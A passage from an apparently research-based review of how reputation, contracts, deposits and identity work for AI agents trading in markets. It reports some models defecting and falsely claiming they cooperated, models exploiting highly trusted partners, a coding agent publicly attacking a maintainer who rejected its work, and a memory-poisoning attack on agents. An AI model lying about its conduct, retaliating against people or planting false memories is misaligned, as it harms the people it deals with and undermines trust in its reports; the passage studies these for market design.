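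Zhu and colleagues also tested the system with agents that always defected. The models gradually stopped helping a single agent of this kind. When two such agents praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, most of the models still earned more than the two did. The models compared the gossip with their own experience and learned to discount some of the lies. When donors could report on their own behaviour, strong reasoning models were mostly honest, but weaker ones sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated.

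In these tests, each agent decided only four times whether to give, and recipients lost nothing by telling the truth. Sellers who compete for the same customers would have more reason to lie about each other.

### Reading a reputation and protecting one

Reputation requires an agent to treat partners according to their records and to look after its own record. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured these two behaviors separately in five small open models. In each trial, a model played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public image score between −5 and +5, accompanied by a short history. In half of the trials, the researchers told the model in the prompt that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half they told it that the choice was anonymous.

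| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners, compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation with no information about reputation | 60% | 20% |

The differences are in percentage points. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow instructions without long reasoning first. Both groups responded to the partner's score, but the reasoning models responded more strongly. This fits the idea that language models can act on a reputation when it is simple and has a clear meaning.

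The models did much less to protect their own reputations than to guard against partners with bad ones. If agents in a market behaved this way, they would refuse many deals without making the market much more honest. When their choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect reputation score of +5 than against those with +4, which suggests that they treated the most trustworthy partners as easy targets.

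The experiment does not show whether reputation can sustain cooperation. No later round took place, so a public choice had no real consequences and defecting always earned more. The reasoning models still cooperated 60 per cent of the time without information about reputation, unlike most of the larger models in CoopEval. Jung and colleagues also used image scoring, so their results do not show whether a model would excuse a partner that had refused help only to cheats. In the study described earlier, the language models that judged actions in three-player games rarely excused such refusals without prompting.

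### Contracts in code and in plain language

CoopEval's contracts were simple lists of payments, but business agreements often depend on wording that someone has to interpret later. *FRP-38*, an early project by the blockchain research group Flashbots, suggested that contracts may work less reliably in complex situations. Contracts helped GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 cooperate in simple games, but results were mixed in a more complicated game about harvesting apples, where GPT-4 sometimes agreed to limits on its harvest, broke them and had to pay the penalty.

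*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared agreements in code with agreements in ordinary language. Two copies of the same model each tried to cross a small board of red and blue squares. One had red chips and the other blue, and entering a square used up a chip of its colour. A player who reached the goal scored 20 points, plus 5 for each remaining chip. The players could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32 per cent of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

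Before the game, the players could negotiate a contract about which squares they would pay for. In the code version, a non-playing language model turned the agreement into a structured list, both players approved it, and the software transferred the chips automatically. A player that could not deliver a promised chip scored zero for the whole game. In the plain-language version, the non-playing model reread the saved conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

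On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with a code contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a plain-language contract. Across all boards, code contracts raised the players' joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

The plain-language contracts covered as much as the code contracts, about 2.6 squares per game. The players needed four between them, so they usually had to make further deals along the way. They agreed on 1.4 of these deals per game with code contracts, but only 0.7 with plain-language contracts. When players with a plain-language contract turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract in their reasoning 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on incomplete agreements. In the data-cleaning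 market, a buyer and seller could make the same mistake by agreeing on how to merge duplicates and then assuming they had also settled who would correct the addresses.

The experiment covered only single games between copies of six models, and most of the models played each board only once per type of contract. It does not show that plain language always makes a poor contract, since a written agreement that both sides had checked for gaps might do better than a saved conversation. It also leaves out the cost of making a contract.

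That cost could matter most when one side needs the deal more than the other. On boards where only one player needed help, code contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Across all types of contract, the models accepted the contracts 86 per cent of the time. If signing had cost anything, the stronger player would have had little reason to sign unless the weaker player covered the cost.

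## When an agent can abandon a bad name

The agents in these experiments could not escape a bad record by changing their names, but a seller in an open market often can. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that this harms honest newcomers.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Their model is a large market in which traders meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma and can look up each name's full history. After every round, each trader stays with probability w, and new traders replace those who leave. If names are permanent, a simple rule supports full cooperation: cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except traders who broke the rule in the previous round. If new names are free, the rule fails, because a trader can cheat in every round and come back each time as a trusted newcomer.

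A new name therefore has to be worth less than an old one with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick achieve this with dues. When a newcomer meets an established trader in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established trader defects some of the time. Cheating saves c now, but the cheat must then return as a newcomer and pay the dues. Their game has b = 2 and c = 1. For other values, the same reasoning shows that dues deter cheating if established traders defect against newcomers with a probability of at least

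c / (w[wb + (1 − w)c]).

The square bracket covers the two kinds of partner a returning cheat can meet. With probability w, the cheat meets an established trader and risks losing b. Otherwise, it meets another newcomer and misses the chance to save c by collecting dues itself.

In the running example, if traders stay for ten rounds on average (w = 0.9), the required probability is 30 per cent. A newcomer then loses about 1.08 in its first round and later recovers 0.27 by collecting dues from others, so over its whole stay it is 0.81 worse off, out of a possible 30. If traders stay for only two rounds on average, the probability rises to 80 per cent and dues take up a fifth of the gains from trade. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and Whitewashing in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, found the same pattern in a model of networks whose users share resources directly, where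 penalising all newcomers did serious damage only when turnover was high.

A market could try to spare honest newcomers by charging dues only after a round in which somebody cheated. But accidental defections would trigger the dues too. If each trader defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, a market of 100 traders gets through 37 per cent of rounds without a defection, while a market of 1,000 gets through only about one in 23,000. Newcomers to a large market would therefore almost always pay.

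Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues. A clean record is worth keeping only if established traders earn sufficiently more than newcomers. Dues create that gap with the least waste because they transfer value from newcomers to established traders. Limiting newcomers to small trades at first wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

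Dues can take many forms. In online trades of cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. A new data-cleaning agent might likewise have to deliver the cleaned file before it gets paid, or work at a discount.

Another approach is to treat strangers according to how recent strangers have behaved. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) report in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* that this nearly eliminated identity resets in their simulations. The result is compatible with Friedman and Resnick's proof. In a large market, one cheat hardly changes how others treat the next stranger, so the policy begins to deter resets only once they have become common.

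### Entry fees and permanent names

A market can also collect dues as an explicit entry fee for each new name. If it shares the fees among existing traders, no value is lost overall, but traders who expect to leave early will not recover what they paid, and others may stay only to collect. If it keeps the fees, some honest traders will not join. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money matters a hundredth as much to rich traders as to poor ones, so a fee large enough to stop the rich from cheating and re-entering keeps the poor out.

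How well a fee works also depends on how quickly a new name can acquire a good record. A cheat that can fake a good record escapes most of the dues, and faking one can be cheap. *AgentValve* (2026) reports a median network fee of 5.5 cents for submitting a feedback record on Ethereum, a public blockchain.

A refundable bond would be easier on honest traders than a fee, because they would get their money back. But it requires an authority to decide who has misbehaved, and Friedman and Resnick thought fees were better suited to an internet whose users distrusted such authorities.

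Their preferred remedy is a name that its owner cannot replace. An intermediary issues each person a single permanent identifier for a given market. People may still trade under ordinary names, but others distrust those names, so using the permanent one commits a person to keeping their record. Newcomers who use it need not accept poor treatment at first.

Permanent names don't have to reveal who is behind them. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. The applicant can now prove that the name is valid, but the intermediary knows only that this person has a name, not which one. Applicants should wait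 a random time before using the name, or the intermediary could guess whose it is.

With AI agents, the applicant has to be the operator, because an operator can create as many agents as it likes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified principal so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. This gives up some of the privacy that the envelope protects. Somebody could also still obtain several identifiers by borrowing other people's identities, as Friedman and Resnick acknowledge. Easily obtained names also have an advantage, because they help a network grow by making it easy to join, as Feldman and Chuang note in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*.

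### When a good reputation becomes tempting to exploit

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a trader gains the same amount from cheating however good its record is. In practice, a seller with a good name attracts larger jobs and bigger advance payments, so it can gain more by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem.

In the model, an agent's reputation has a level, which reflects how good its ratings are, and a depth, which reflects how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and they determine the volume of business clients give the agent. In the simulations, volume is the square root of level times depth, so an agent with perfect ratings but a depth of 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum. In each period the agent either serves its clients honestly, choosing how much to spend on quality, or takes what it can from them and restarts with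 a low level and depth.

Four quantities determine its choice. The letters f and a, which stood for error rates earlier, have new meanings here:

- θ is the share of the entrusted volume that a cheating agent can take.
- f is the fee an honest agent earns per unit of volume.
- κ is the stake per unit of volume, which the agent loses if it cheats.
- a is the cost per period of each unit of capital locked in the stake, such as the interest it could have earned elsewhere.

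Suppose an agent with a perfect reputation handles 100 dollars per period, with θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and no stake. It can take 70 dollars once, or earn 6 dollars in every period. With a discount factor β of 0.95, the fees are worth 6/(1 − 0.95) = 120 dollars today, so honesty looks better than taking the 70. With β = 0.90, they are worth only 60 dollars, so taking the 70 looks better. The discount factor is higher when clients arrive more often. It is in effect lower when something might end the fees early, such as a model update that wipes the agent's record.

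The main result concerns reputations that change very little with each deal, so that an honest agent can count on roughly the same volume from one period to the next. At volume v, honest work is then worth (f − aκ)v/(1 − β), while cheating brings in (θ − κ)v at once. What the agent earns after a restart does not depend on how much business it had before. The temptation to cheat, meaning the value of cheating minus the value of staying honest, therefore rises with reputation if

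(θ − κ)(1 − β) − f + aκ > 0

and falls with reputation if the left-hand side is negative. In the example without a stake, the left-hand side is −0.025 at β = 0.95 and +0.01 at β = 0.90. A stake of 0.3 with a = 0.02 lowers the second figure to −0.014. Cheating now brings in 40 dollars instead of 70, while the fees, after paying for the locked capital, are still worth 54.

These figures describe an agent that handles other people's money for a thin margin. In the cash sale of the cleaned file, where the buyer paid 2 in advance and careful work cost 1, a cheating seller keeps the whole payment (θ = 1) and an honest one keeps half (f = 0.5). In that case, temptation rises with reputation only if β is below 0.5. Reputation therefore deters cheating much better among sellers with high margins than among intermediaries that earn small fees.

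### Rising temptation is not the same as profitable cheating

The sign of the expression shows how temptation changes as reputation grows. Whether cheating is profitable at a given reputation also depends on what happens after the agent restarts under a new name. In the simulations, re-entering the market costs 0.05, or 5 dollars in the example, and a new name starts with 1 dollar of business per period. The table applies Gatta and colleagues' formula for slowly changing reputations to the example, using this re-entry cost and two others.

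| β | Stake κ | Re-entry cost | As reputation grows, temptation | Cheating pays for agents that handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | $5 | falls | no amount |
| 0.95 | 0 | $0 | falls | less than $27 |
| 0.90 | 0 | $5 | rises | more than $45 |
| 0.90 | 0 | $12 | rises | no amount |
| 0.90 | 0.3 | $5 | falls | no amount |

In the second row, temptation falls as reputation rises, yet small agents still cheat. An agent that handles 20 dollars earns 1.20 dollars per period by staying honest, which is worth 24 dollars today. If it cheats, it takes 14 dollars immediately and can then steal 70 cents per period under new names, which is worth another 13.30 dollars today, for a total of 27.30 dollars. In the fourth row, temptation rises with reputation, but re-entry is so expensive that even the most reputable agent stays honest.

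The third row is the most worrying for a marketplace, because the agents that cheat are the ones clients trust most. Clients in the model do not anticipate this and entrust more business to agents with better records. Clients would remove the problem if together they entrusted less than 45 dollars to each agent, but each client would need to know how much the others had entrusted to the same agent. *AgentValve* criticises buyers' software that turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision, because the score does not limit how much the buyer can lose.

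### What stakes and restarts change

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically and measured the share of combinations of level and depth at which cheating is profitable. They compared discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9 and capital costs of 0.01 and 0.05. Larger stakes generally reduced this share, as did a higher discount factor or a lower capital cost.

In a further test, with β = 0.9 and a = 0.03, each period's events moved reputation only 0.1 per cent of the way towards its new value. Without a stake, agents with strong reputations cheated, and according to the formula they account for about 48 per cent of all combinations. With a stake of 0.3, cheating was not advantageous in any combination.

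That stake was larger than necessary. By the same formula, about 8 per cent of volume would be enough, whereas an agent that ignored the future would have to stake about 61 per cent. The prospect of future fees therefore removes the need for most of the deposit, even in a market where reputation alone would fail.

The researchers also compared agents that had to restart after cheating with agents that kept their name and merely received a bad rating. Forced restarts generally left less room for profitable cheating, because an agent that keeps its name also keeps most of its record. If reputations move by 0.1 per cent per period, a theft lowers a perfect rating from 1 to 0.999, and the agent can steal almost as much again in the next period. A marketplace therefore has to make the old name worthless after a serious breach, whether or not the agent chooses to drop it.

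Feldman, Lai and colleagues also worried about "traitors", users who build up a good name and then exploit it. They proposed counting only recent behaviour, so that a long history of good conduct could not offset a series of new offences. But faster updating also helps a cheat recover. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, an agent that restarts at a depth of 0.01 needs more than 2,200 periods to reach 0.5 if depth updates at a rate of 0.001, but only 23 at a rate of 0.1. Ideally, then, reputation would fall quickly and recover slowly, though honest newcomers would still have to build theirs just as slowly.

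The simple formula also becomes less accurate with faster updating. As the researchers raised the update rates from 0.001 to 0.2, the boundary between honest and dishonest agents moved away from the formula's prediction, and temptation no longer rose with reputation among agents with low ratings.

Stakes can discourage theft but also make careful work less attractive. An agent profits from quality only through the extra business that a better reputation brings, and it has to lock up more capital for each extra unit of business. With a = 0.02 and κ = 0.3, this reduces what it keeps from 6 cents per dollar of volume to 5.4. Gatta and colleagues conclude that enforcement may reduce honest agents' investment in quality. When reputations hardly change, an agent has little reason to spend on quality with or without stakes. An "honest" agent in the main result is therefore one that does not steal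 the money, but it may still give a customer file only a quick pass.

### Undetected cheating and expensive stakes

The model assumes that a cheating agent always loses its stake. If the market catches it only with probability p, the expected loss is pκ, while an honest agent still pays to lock up the whole of κ. The expression becomes

(θ − pκ)(1 − β) − f + aκ.

With the stake of 0.3 from the example and p = 1/2, it is +0.001 instead of −0.014, so temptation rises with reputation again. Even this result is optimistic because it assumes that agents restart after every theft, whereas an uncaught agent would keep both its good name and its stake.

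Wrongful penalties have a similar effect. If an honest agent had a 5 per cent chance each period of wrongly losing its stake, its earnings would fall by 1.5 cents per dollar of volume, which also brings the expression to +0.001. Stakes therefore need an evaluator at least as reliable as the one paid commitments need.

Capital costs limit how well stakes work even when detection is perfect. A larger stake lowers the expression only if a is below 1 − β, because an honest agent that keeps its stake locked up indefinitely gives up income worth aκ/(1 − β) today. If a equals 1 − β, this is exactly κ, so honesty costs the agent as much as losing the stake would. This would happen if the agent discounted the future only because money earns interest. If the agent discounts mainly because it may soon leave the market, 1 − β can be well above a, and the stake works. Deposits therefore seem most useful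 for agents with short or uncertain careers, provided that those who leave honestly get their money back promptly.

Gatta and colleagues also assume that a is smaller than f, so the stake never costs more than honest work earns. Without this restriction, a marketplace could require so much collateral that honest agents would leave. At a = 0.1 and κ = 0.6, for instance, the cost of locking up capital would equal the whole fee of 6 cents per dollar. The researchers suggest that excessive stakes might even make cheating profitable for more agents, but leave the question to later work.

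To keep the cost down, they propose that a marketplace pay interest on stakes or accept assets that have few other uses. Interest seems the safer choice, since an agent may care little about losing an asset it cannot use elsewhere.

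## What short memory, copying and model updates change

An operator may deliberately reset an agent's identity to escape a bad record. But an AI agent can also become detached from its record when nobody is trying to cheat, because it forgets, runs as many copies at once and changes with each model update. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) concludes from such traits that reputation cannot work for language-model agents. The paper argues that reputation requires someone who persists, remembers and suffers from losing a good name. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a memory store, and any of these can be replaced while the agent's name stays the same.

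The table shows how each trait affects the two remedies when the reputation belongs to a single agent.

| Trait | Paid commitment | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Short memory | Works if someone outside the agent keeps the terms and the money | Works if buyers can find and read an outside record |
| Copying | Every deal needs its own deposit | Identical copies can share a record, but one copy's fault harms them all |
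| Model updates | The limits on ε and δ stay where they were | Old records predict less, and wiping them makes cheating more tempting |

### Memory kept outside the agent

An agent that stores nothing between tasks cannot recall that a seller cheated it last week. This matters less among strangers, because a buyer dealing with an unknown seller has to rely on other buyers' experience anyway. But the agent must be able to read a record of that experience kept by someone else.

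Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, distinguish between memory that belongs to one agent, one organisation and a whole community. An agent's notes about its own work are often of little use to others, but an observation that a data source is out of date helps everyone who might use that source. The researchers built Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they added software that uses a small language model to write the rating after each tool call, so the agent doesn't have to remember to.

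Cairn also discounts old ratings by design. Every rating loses half its weight in three days, and a score drifts back towards a neutral 0.5 unless new ratings arrive. By Cairn's formula, ten of the worst possible ratings in a row would push a new seller down to 0.18, but after nine days without further ratings it would be back at 0.44. A cheat could therefore recover most of its standing by waiting, without changing its name. The discounting also keeps scores low for honest sellers with few customers. One that receives a perfect rating every three days never scores above 0.60, however long it has been in business. Such fast discounting is better suited to an online service that can break overnight than to a data cleaner whose mistakes come to light weeks later.

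Short memory also makes bad agents harder to identify when others refuse to deal with them, and indirect reciprocity depends on such refusals. In simulations, Chard and colleagues measured how well the scores identified agents that always gave wrong answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection was perfect when agents picked their partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above a fixed score, because nobody dealt with the bad agents any more and no new ratings arrived while the old ones faded. A market with a short record would need occasional test purchases, or bad ratings that fade more slowly than good ones.

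Gossip can replace a central scorekeeper, as it did in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, but their agents still relied on a message log that everyone could read.

Agents may also fail to find the right entry. Given only a description of a task, Cairn included the tool or data source that an agent had used in its top five suggestions, out of 218 candidates, 65 per cent of the time. For tools and data sources with mostly negative ratings, the figure was 34 per cent. A buyer that searches for "data cleaning" may therefore never see the warnings about a bad seller, so it should look the seller up by name before hiring it.

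Giving an agent more history to read does not always help. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions when it saw one past round and in 25 per cent when it saw 80. Three other models almost always cooperated, however many rounds they saw. These tests switched off the models' reasoning, and the results for GPT-OSS-20B varied a lot between runs. Still, the results fit CoopEval's finding that a longer record did not make reputation work better, and suggest that a short, clear summary may serve a buyer better than a full transcript.

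Hu and colleagues ask instead whether the cheating agent itself remembers being punished. They imagine a "virtual jail", in which an agent's instructions state that it has been punished for past misconduct. The agent may write contrite sentences, but the lesson disappears when its context resets. They infer that sanctions cannot deter such an agent.

The inference holds for an agent considered alone. But a market can also punish agents through selection, as in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, if whoever chooses which agents to run remembers how they behaved.

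A deposit requires even less memory. It protects a buyer that has never heard of the seller and will forget it by tomorrow. But someone has to keep a record of the terms, including what counts as a clean file, when the work is due and how to claim compensation. If the buyer's agent has forgotten the agreement by the time the parcels come back, nobody makes a claim, and the effect is the same as weak enforcement.

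The agent's own notes are a poor place to keep these terms. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2 per cent success, using only ordinary queries. A signed copy stored outside both agents is safer, especially if it includes a date when someone must check the work.

### What one copy reveals about another

If two agents run the same model with the same instructions and tools, a rating of either is evidence about the other, so pooling their ratings can solve the problem of having too few for each agent. Suppose an operator runs 100 identical data cleaners, and each receives one perfect rating every three days. Under Cairn's formula, no cleaner's score could exceed 0.60 based on its own ratings alone, but a shared score based on all their ratings would stay above 0.97.

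A bad reputation spreads between copies just as easily as a good one. If one copy garbles addresses that contain accents, the others probably do too, and buyers are right to avoid them all. But buyers may also avoid every copy after a problem that affected only one, such as a corrupted input file.

Shared records affect incentives differently depending on who owns the copies. An operator that owns all 100 copies bears all the harm when one damages their shared name. But many sellers that share a model have different owners. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of agents in which most products relied on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

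Suppose n independent operators sell data cleaning with the same model, and buyers see only a rating for the model. As before, a quick pass saves the seller 1, and the group loses 4 in later deals, but the operator responsible bears only 4/n of that loss. With four or more operators, that operator loses no more than it saves by skimping.

Economists call this a problem of collective reputation. In Jean Tirole's 1996 paper *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, outsiders observe each person's past only imperfectly, so they judge people partly by their group. Those who join after a scandal inherit the distrust. Since honesty brings them little benefit, they may behave badly too, and the group's bad reputation can outlast everyone who caused it. A careful operator can escape a model's bad reputation more easily than these members can escape their group's, by switching to another model. The operators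 that stay may then be less careful on average, which would make the model's bad reputation more accurate.

One copy of a model is also not good evidence about how another will behave when their instructions differ. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tested four small open models in 53 environmental policy scenarios, with and without assigned roles, or personas. The personas made the models less likely to choose actions in line with their payoffs. A record for "agents that run on Qwen" would therefore mix sellers that behave differently, so a useful shared record has to cover the instructions and tools as well as the model.

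Someone can also imitate an agent without access to any of these parts. Hu and colleagues describe "fork laundering", in which an outsider could send a trusted agent many queries, train a replica on its answers and offer a modified version that benefits from its resemblance to the original.

Copies can give ratings as well as receive them. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that gave every peer the worst rating did little harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly all honest agents. An operator that can create a thousand raters in an afternoon can make its own copies the majority, so a rating system has to limit the combined weight of ratings from one operator's copies.

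Money is harder to copy, so a deposit of 2 can back only one deal at a time with δ = 2. If the operator uses it to back two deals at once and both go wrong, each buyer receives 1, which is below the 1.3 needed to deter fake committers. Both deals are more likely to go wrong when identical copies handle them, because whatever causes one copy to fail will often affect the other. A marketplace that accepts deposits must therefore check that the money does not already secure another agreement.

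Operators can still use copies to limit their losses, for example by giving each copy its own legal owner and a small deposit, so that a claim against one cannot reach the money behind the others. Running many jobs across copies also makes penalties a predictable expense. Suppose an evaluator catches 40 per cent of quick passes and awards the buyer 2 each time. A seller with a single job might not want to risk losing 2 to save 1, but an operator whose copies skimp on 1,000 jobs saves 1,000 and can expect to pay about 800.

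### Names that change hands

A good record can also pass to somebody who did nothing to earn it. Steven Tadelis's 1999 paper *What's in a Name?* models firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers cannot see when a name changes owner. It shows that no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names, because careless firms also profit from starting out with customers' trust. In an agent market, someone could buy a name with years of good ratings and use it for a different data cleaner.

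Selling names also has an advantage. An operator about to leave the market has little reason to protect its record unless it can sell that record along with the name. But the sale is hidden. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity, the name that a registry shows, from its economic identity, the party responsible for it. A market could allow sales and still protect buyers by publishing every change in economic identity.

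An update resembles a hidden sale because the agent keeps its name while the system behind it changes. Hu and colleagues use the term config-swap laundering for cases where an operator deliberately replaces the model, instructions or tools and keeps the agent's record. The model can also change without the operator's knowledge, because providers regularly change the models behind a stable name.

### Two examples of what an update does to a record

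The figures here are hypothetical. Suppose buyers can look up 40 per cent of the sellers they meet, so q = 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.25 in the running example. Sellers then update, and half of the records now describe older versions. Buyers ignore those records and treat the sellers as unknown, so q falls to 0.2. A quick pass still saves 1, but the expected loss from it drops from 1.6 to 0.8, so the seller gains by cheating.

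The conditions for paid commitment stay the same. The arrangement cost ε must still be below 2, and with ε = 0.4 the compensation δ must still exceed 1.3. These thresholds would change only if the new version altered the cost or the value of careful work.

The other example uses Gatta and colleagues' agent, which handles 100 dollars per period, earns 6 dollars by staying honest and can take 70 by cheating. With a discount factor β of 0.95, its future fees are worth 120 dollars today. If each period also carries a chance u = 0.05 that an update wipes the agent's record and makes it start over, the fees from its present reputation must be discounted by β(1 − u) = 0.9025 and are worth only about 62 dollars. The temptation coefficient, which is negative when a better reputation strengthens honesty, rises from −0.025 to about +0.008. With a re-entry cost of 5 dollars, cheating is then more profitable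 than honesty for any agent that handles more than about 53 dollars per period.

The 30 per cent stake considered earlier would make the coefficient negative again, since an update does not touch the deposit.

The second example shows a drawback of one remedy that Hu and colleagues recommend. They would tie each identity cryptographically to the exact model, instructions, tools and memory, and reset the reputation whenever any of these changes. This would stop an operator from hiding a worse agent behind an old name, but it would also raise u for honest operators, many of whom adjust their instructions often. In the example, the coefficient turns positive once u exceeds about 3.8 per cent, or one reset every 27 periods on average.

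### How much behaviour survives an update

Whether a market should discard old records depends on how much updates change an agent's behaviour, and the evidence on language models is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared successive models from the same providers in cooperation games. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and tended to fall from one generation to the next. Rates among Google's models ranged from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent and tended to rise. Neither improvements in capability nor the providers' announcements predicted these shifts.

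*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found more continuity between older and newer models. It tested four newer models from three providers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, the bias towards cooperation was at least as strong as the one researchers had documented in earlier models. The two results may be compatible, since the tests differ and a model family can keep the same general bias while its rate of cooperation in a given game changes a lot. That rate matters more to a buyer than the general bias does.

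Updates to simpler systems can change their behaviour very little. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) compared two versions of a deterministic credit model with no language model. The newer version, which used more data, changed 23 of 1,937 decisions (1.2 per cent). Discarding the old record after such an update would waste information that is still almost entirely valid.

Part of an agent's behaviour comes from its stored memory, which an operator can carry over to a new model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) examined what happens when one model reads memory written by another. Memories stored in fixed fields transferred reliably, according to the summary in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026). With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced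 which. An operator that wants a data-cleaning agent to keep its habits would therefore do better to store a customer's rules in fixed fields than in notes.

Buyers cannot easily detect a change by questioning the agent. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put 24 questions about rules and authority to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the two models gave matching answers to all of them despite coming from different companies. A harder test might have separated them, but any fixed test covers only the behaviour it samples. Someone buying a cleaned file would learn more from testing the agent on a sample of messy addresses than from asking about its principles.

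These findings support keeping old records but giving them less weight, rather than trusting them fully or deleting them. Kalu and colleagues recommend a separate reputation for each version. A buyer could then start from the previous version's record and rely on it more if the new version performs similarly on test files. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a version change cancels earlier evidence until the agent passes new checks.

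### Old promises and new versions

Suppose a seller's agent agrees on Monday to clean a file by Friday, and its operator installs a new model on Wednesday. The operator still owes the work or the compensation because it made the promise through its agent, just as a company is still bound by its contracts after it replaces a machine.

Copying makes the case harder. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) examines whether two processes that start from the same memory are both the original agent. It distinguishes migration, in which one agent moves to a new model or server, from replication and descent. If both copies remember Monday's promise, both may start cleaning the file, or each may leave it to the other. The buyer is owed one clean file either way, so the operator has to assign the job to one copy.

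Qin and colleagues would settle such matters by defining an agent by a signed contract instead of by its model. Their contract, proposed for robots that keep learning, states what the agent is for, what it may do and who may update it. A short digital fingerprint of the contract serves as the agent's identity. The agent can learn new skills without altering the fingerprint, but a change of model supplier requires the operator's signature and goes on a public record. The contract could also list outstanding promises, so that an operator could not install a new version without signing for them.

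A signature establishes who owes the work, but the new version still has to do it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested how well agents use an identity installed in their stored files. They gave three versions of GPT-5.6 16 invented identities, each with a name, a predecessor, a mission, values and a way of addressing a particular collaborator. The agents named their predecessor in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one when asked to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from. In a follow-up with eight of the identities, seven of eight answers included the agent's name, its predecessor and the form of address when the question asked for those details. When the question was open, no answer included all three.

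The agents therefore had the facts but left them out unless the question asked for them. When they had to apply their installed values and habits to new decisions, their average grades ranged from 56 to 83 per cent, depending on the model and the set of identities. The grades are uncertain, because a second grading model marked half of the test and scored the same answers 12.5 points lower overall. Zhao and Zhao did not move any agent from one model to another, so the effect of an actual update remains untested.

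The new version of an agent should be shown an earlier promise when the work is due, because an agent that can recite an old agreement on request may not think of it while cleaning the file. Its assurances are also weak evidence that it will keep the promise. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) shows how an agent can keep telling the same story about itself while the state that governs its behaviour drifts.

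### Giving the reputation to the operator

Many of these difficulties shrink if the record belongs to the operator. A firm remembers its penalties, is responsible for every copy of its agent and outlasts model updates. In the two worked examples, q would return to 0.4 and u to zero if buyers still held the operator's past conduct against it. An operator's record also puts the incentive on the operator, which chooses between a careful data cleaner and a cheap one.

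An operator's record is less useful for predicting how well a particular agent will work, so buyers have reason to consult the version's record too. Kalu and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which a coding agent submitted a poor contribution to an open-source project. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. The researchers suggest that maintainers may need evidence about both the agent and its operator before granting trust.

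Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator responsible works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable owners. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents, because the person at the top of a long chain takes the blame for actions they could not foresee or control. It fails completely for agents with no owner, such as those that pay for their own computing and keep running after their creators have left.

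The objection about chains seems weaker in a market with contracts. A seller that subcontracts the address corrections can remain liable to its customer and demand a deposit from the subcontractor, as builders do. Ownerless agents are a real gap, but a market could exclude them or admit them only with deposits large enough to work without reputation. Hu and colleagues also discuss a legal proposal for "algorithmic corporations", run by AI systems and owned by humans, that could hold property and be sued in their own name.

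Operators are not fully permanent either, because one person can register several companies, close one that has a bad reputation or sell one that has a good reputation. Doing this costs more than creating a new agent, so resets and traded names are less of a problem with operators than with agents, but they remain possible.

Verification makes a market less open. A student with a good data-cleaning agent but no registered business may be unable to join, or may join with an empty record and compete against a firm that collects ratings from a thousand copies of its agent. A firm that risks its whole reputation on every agent may also hesitate to offer an experimental one.

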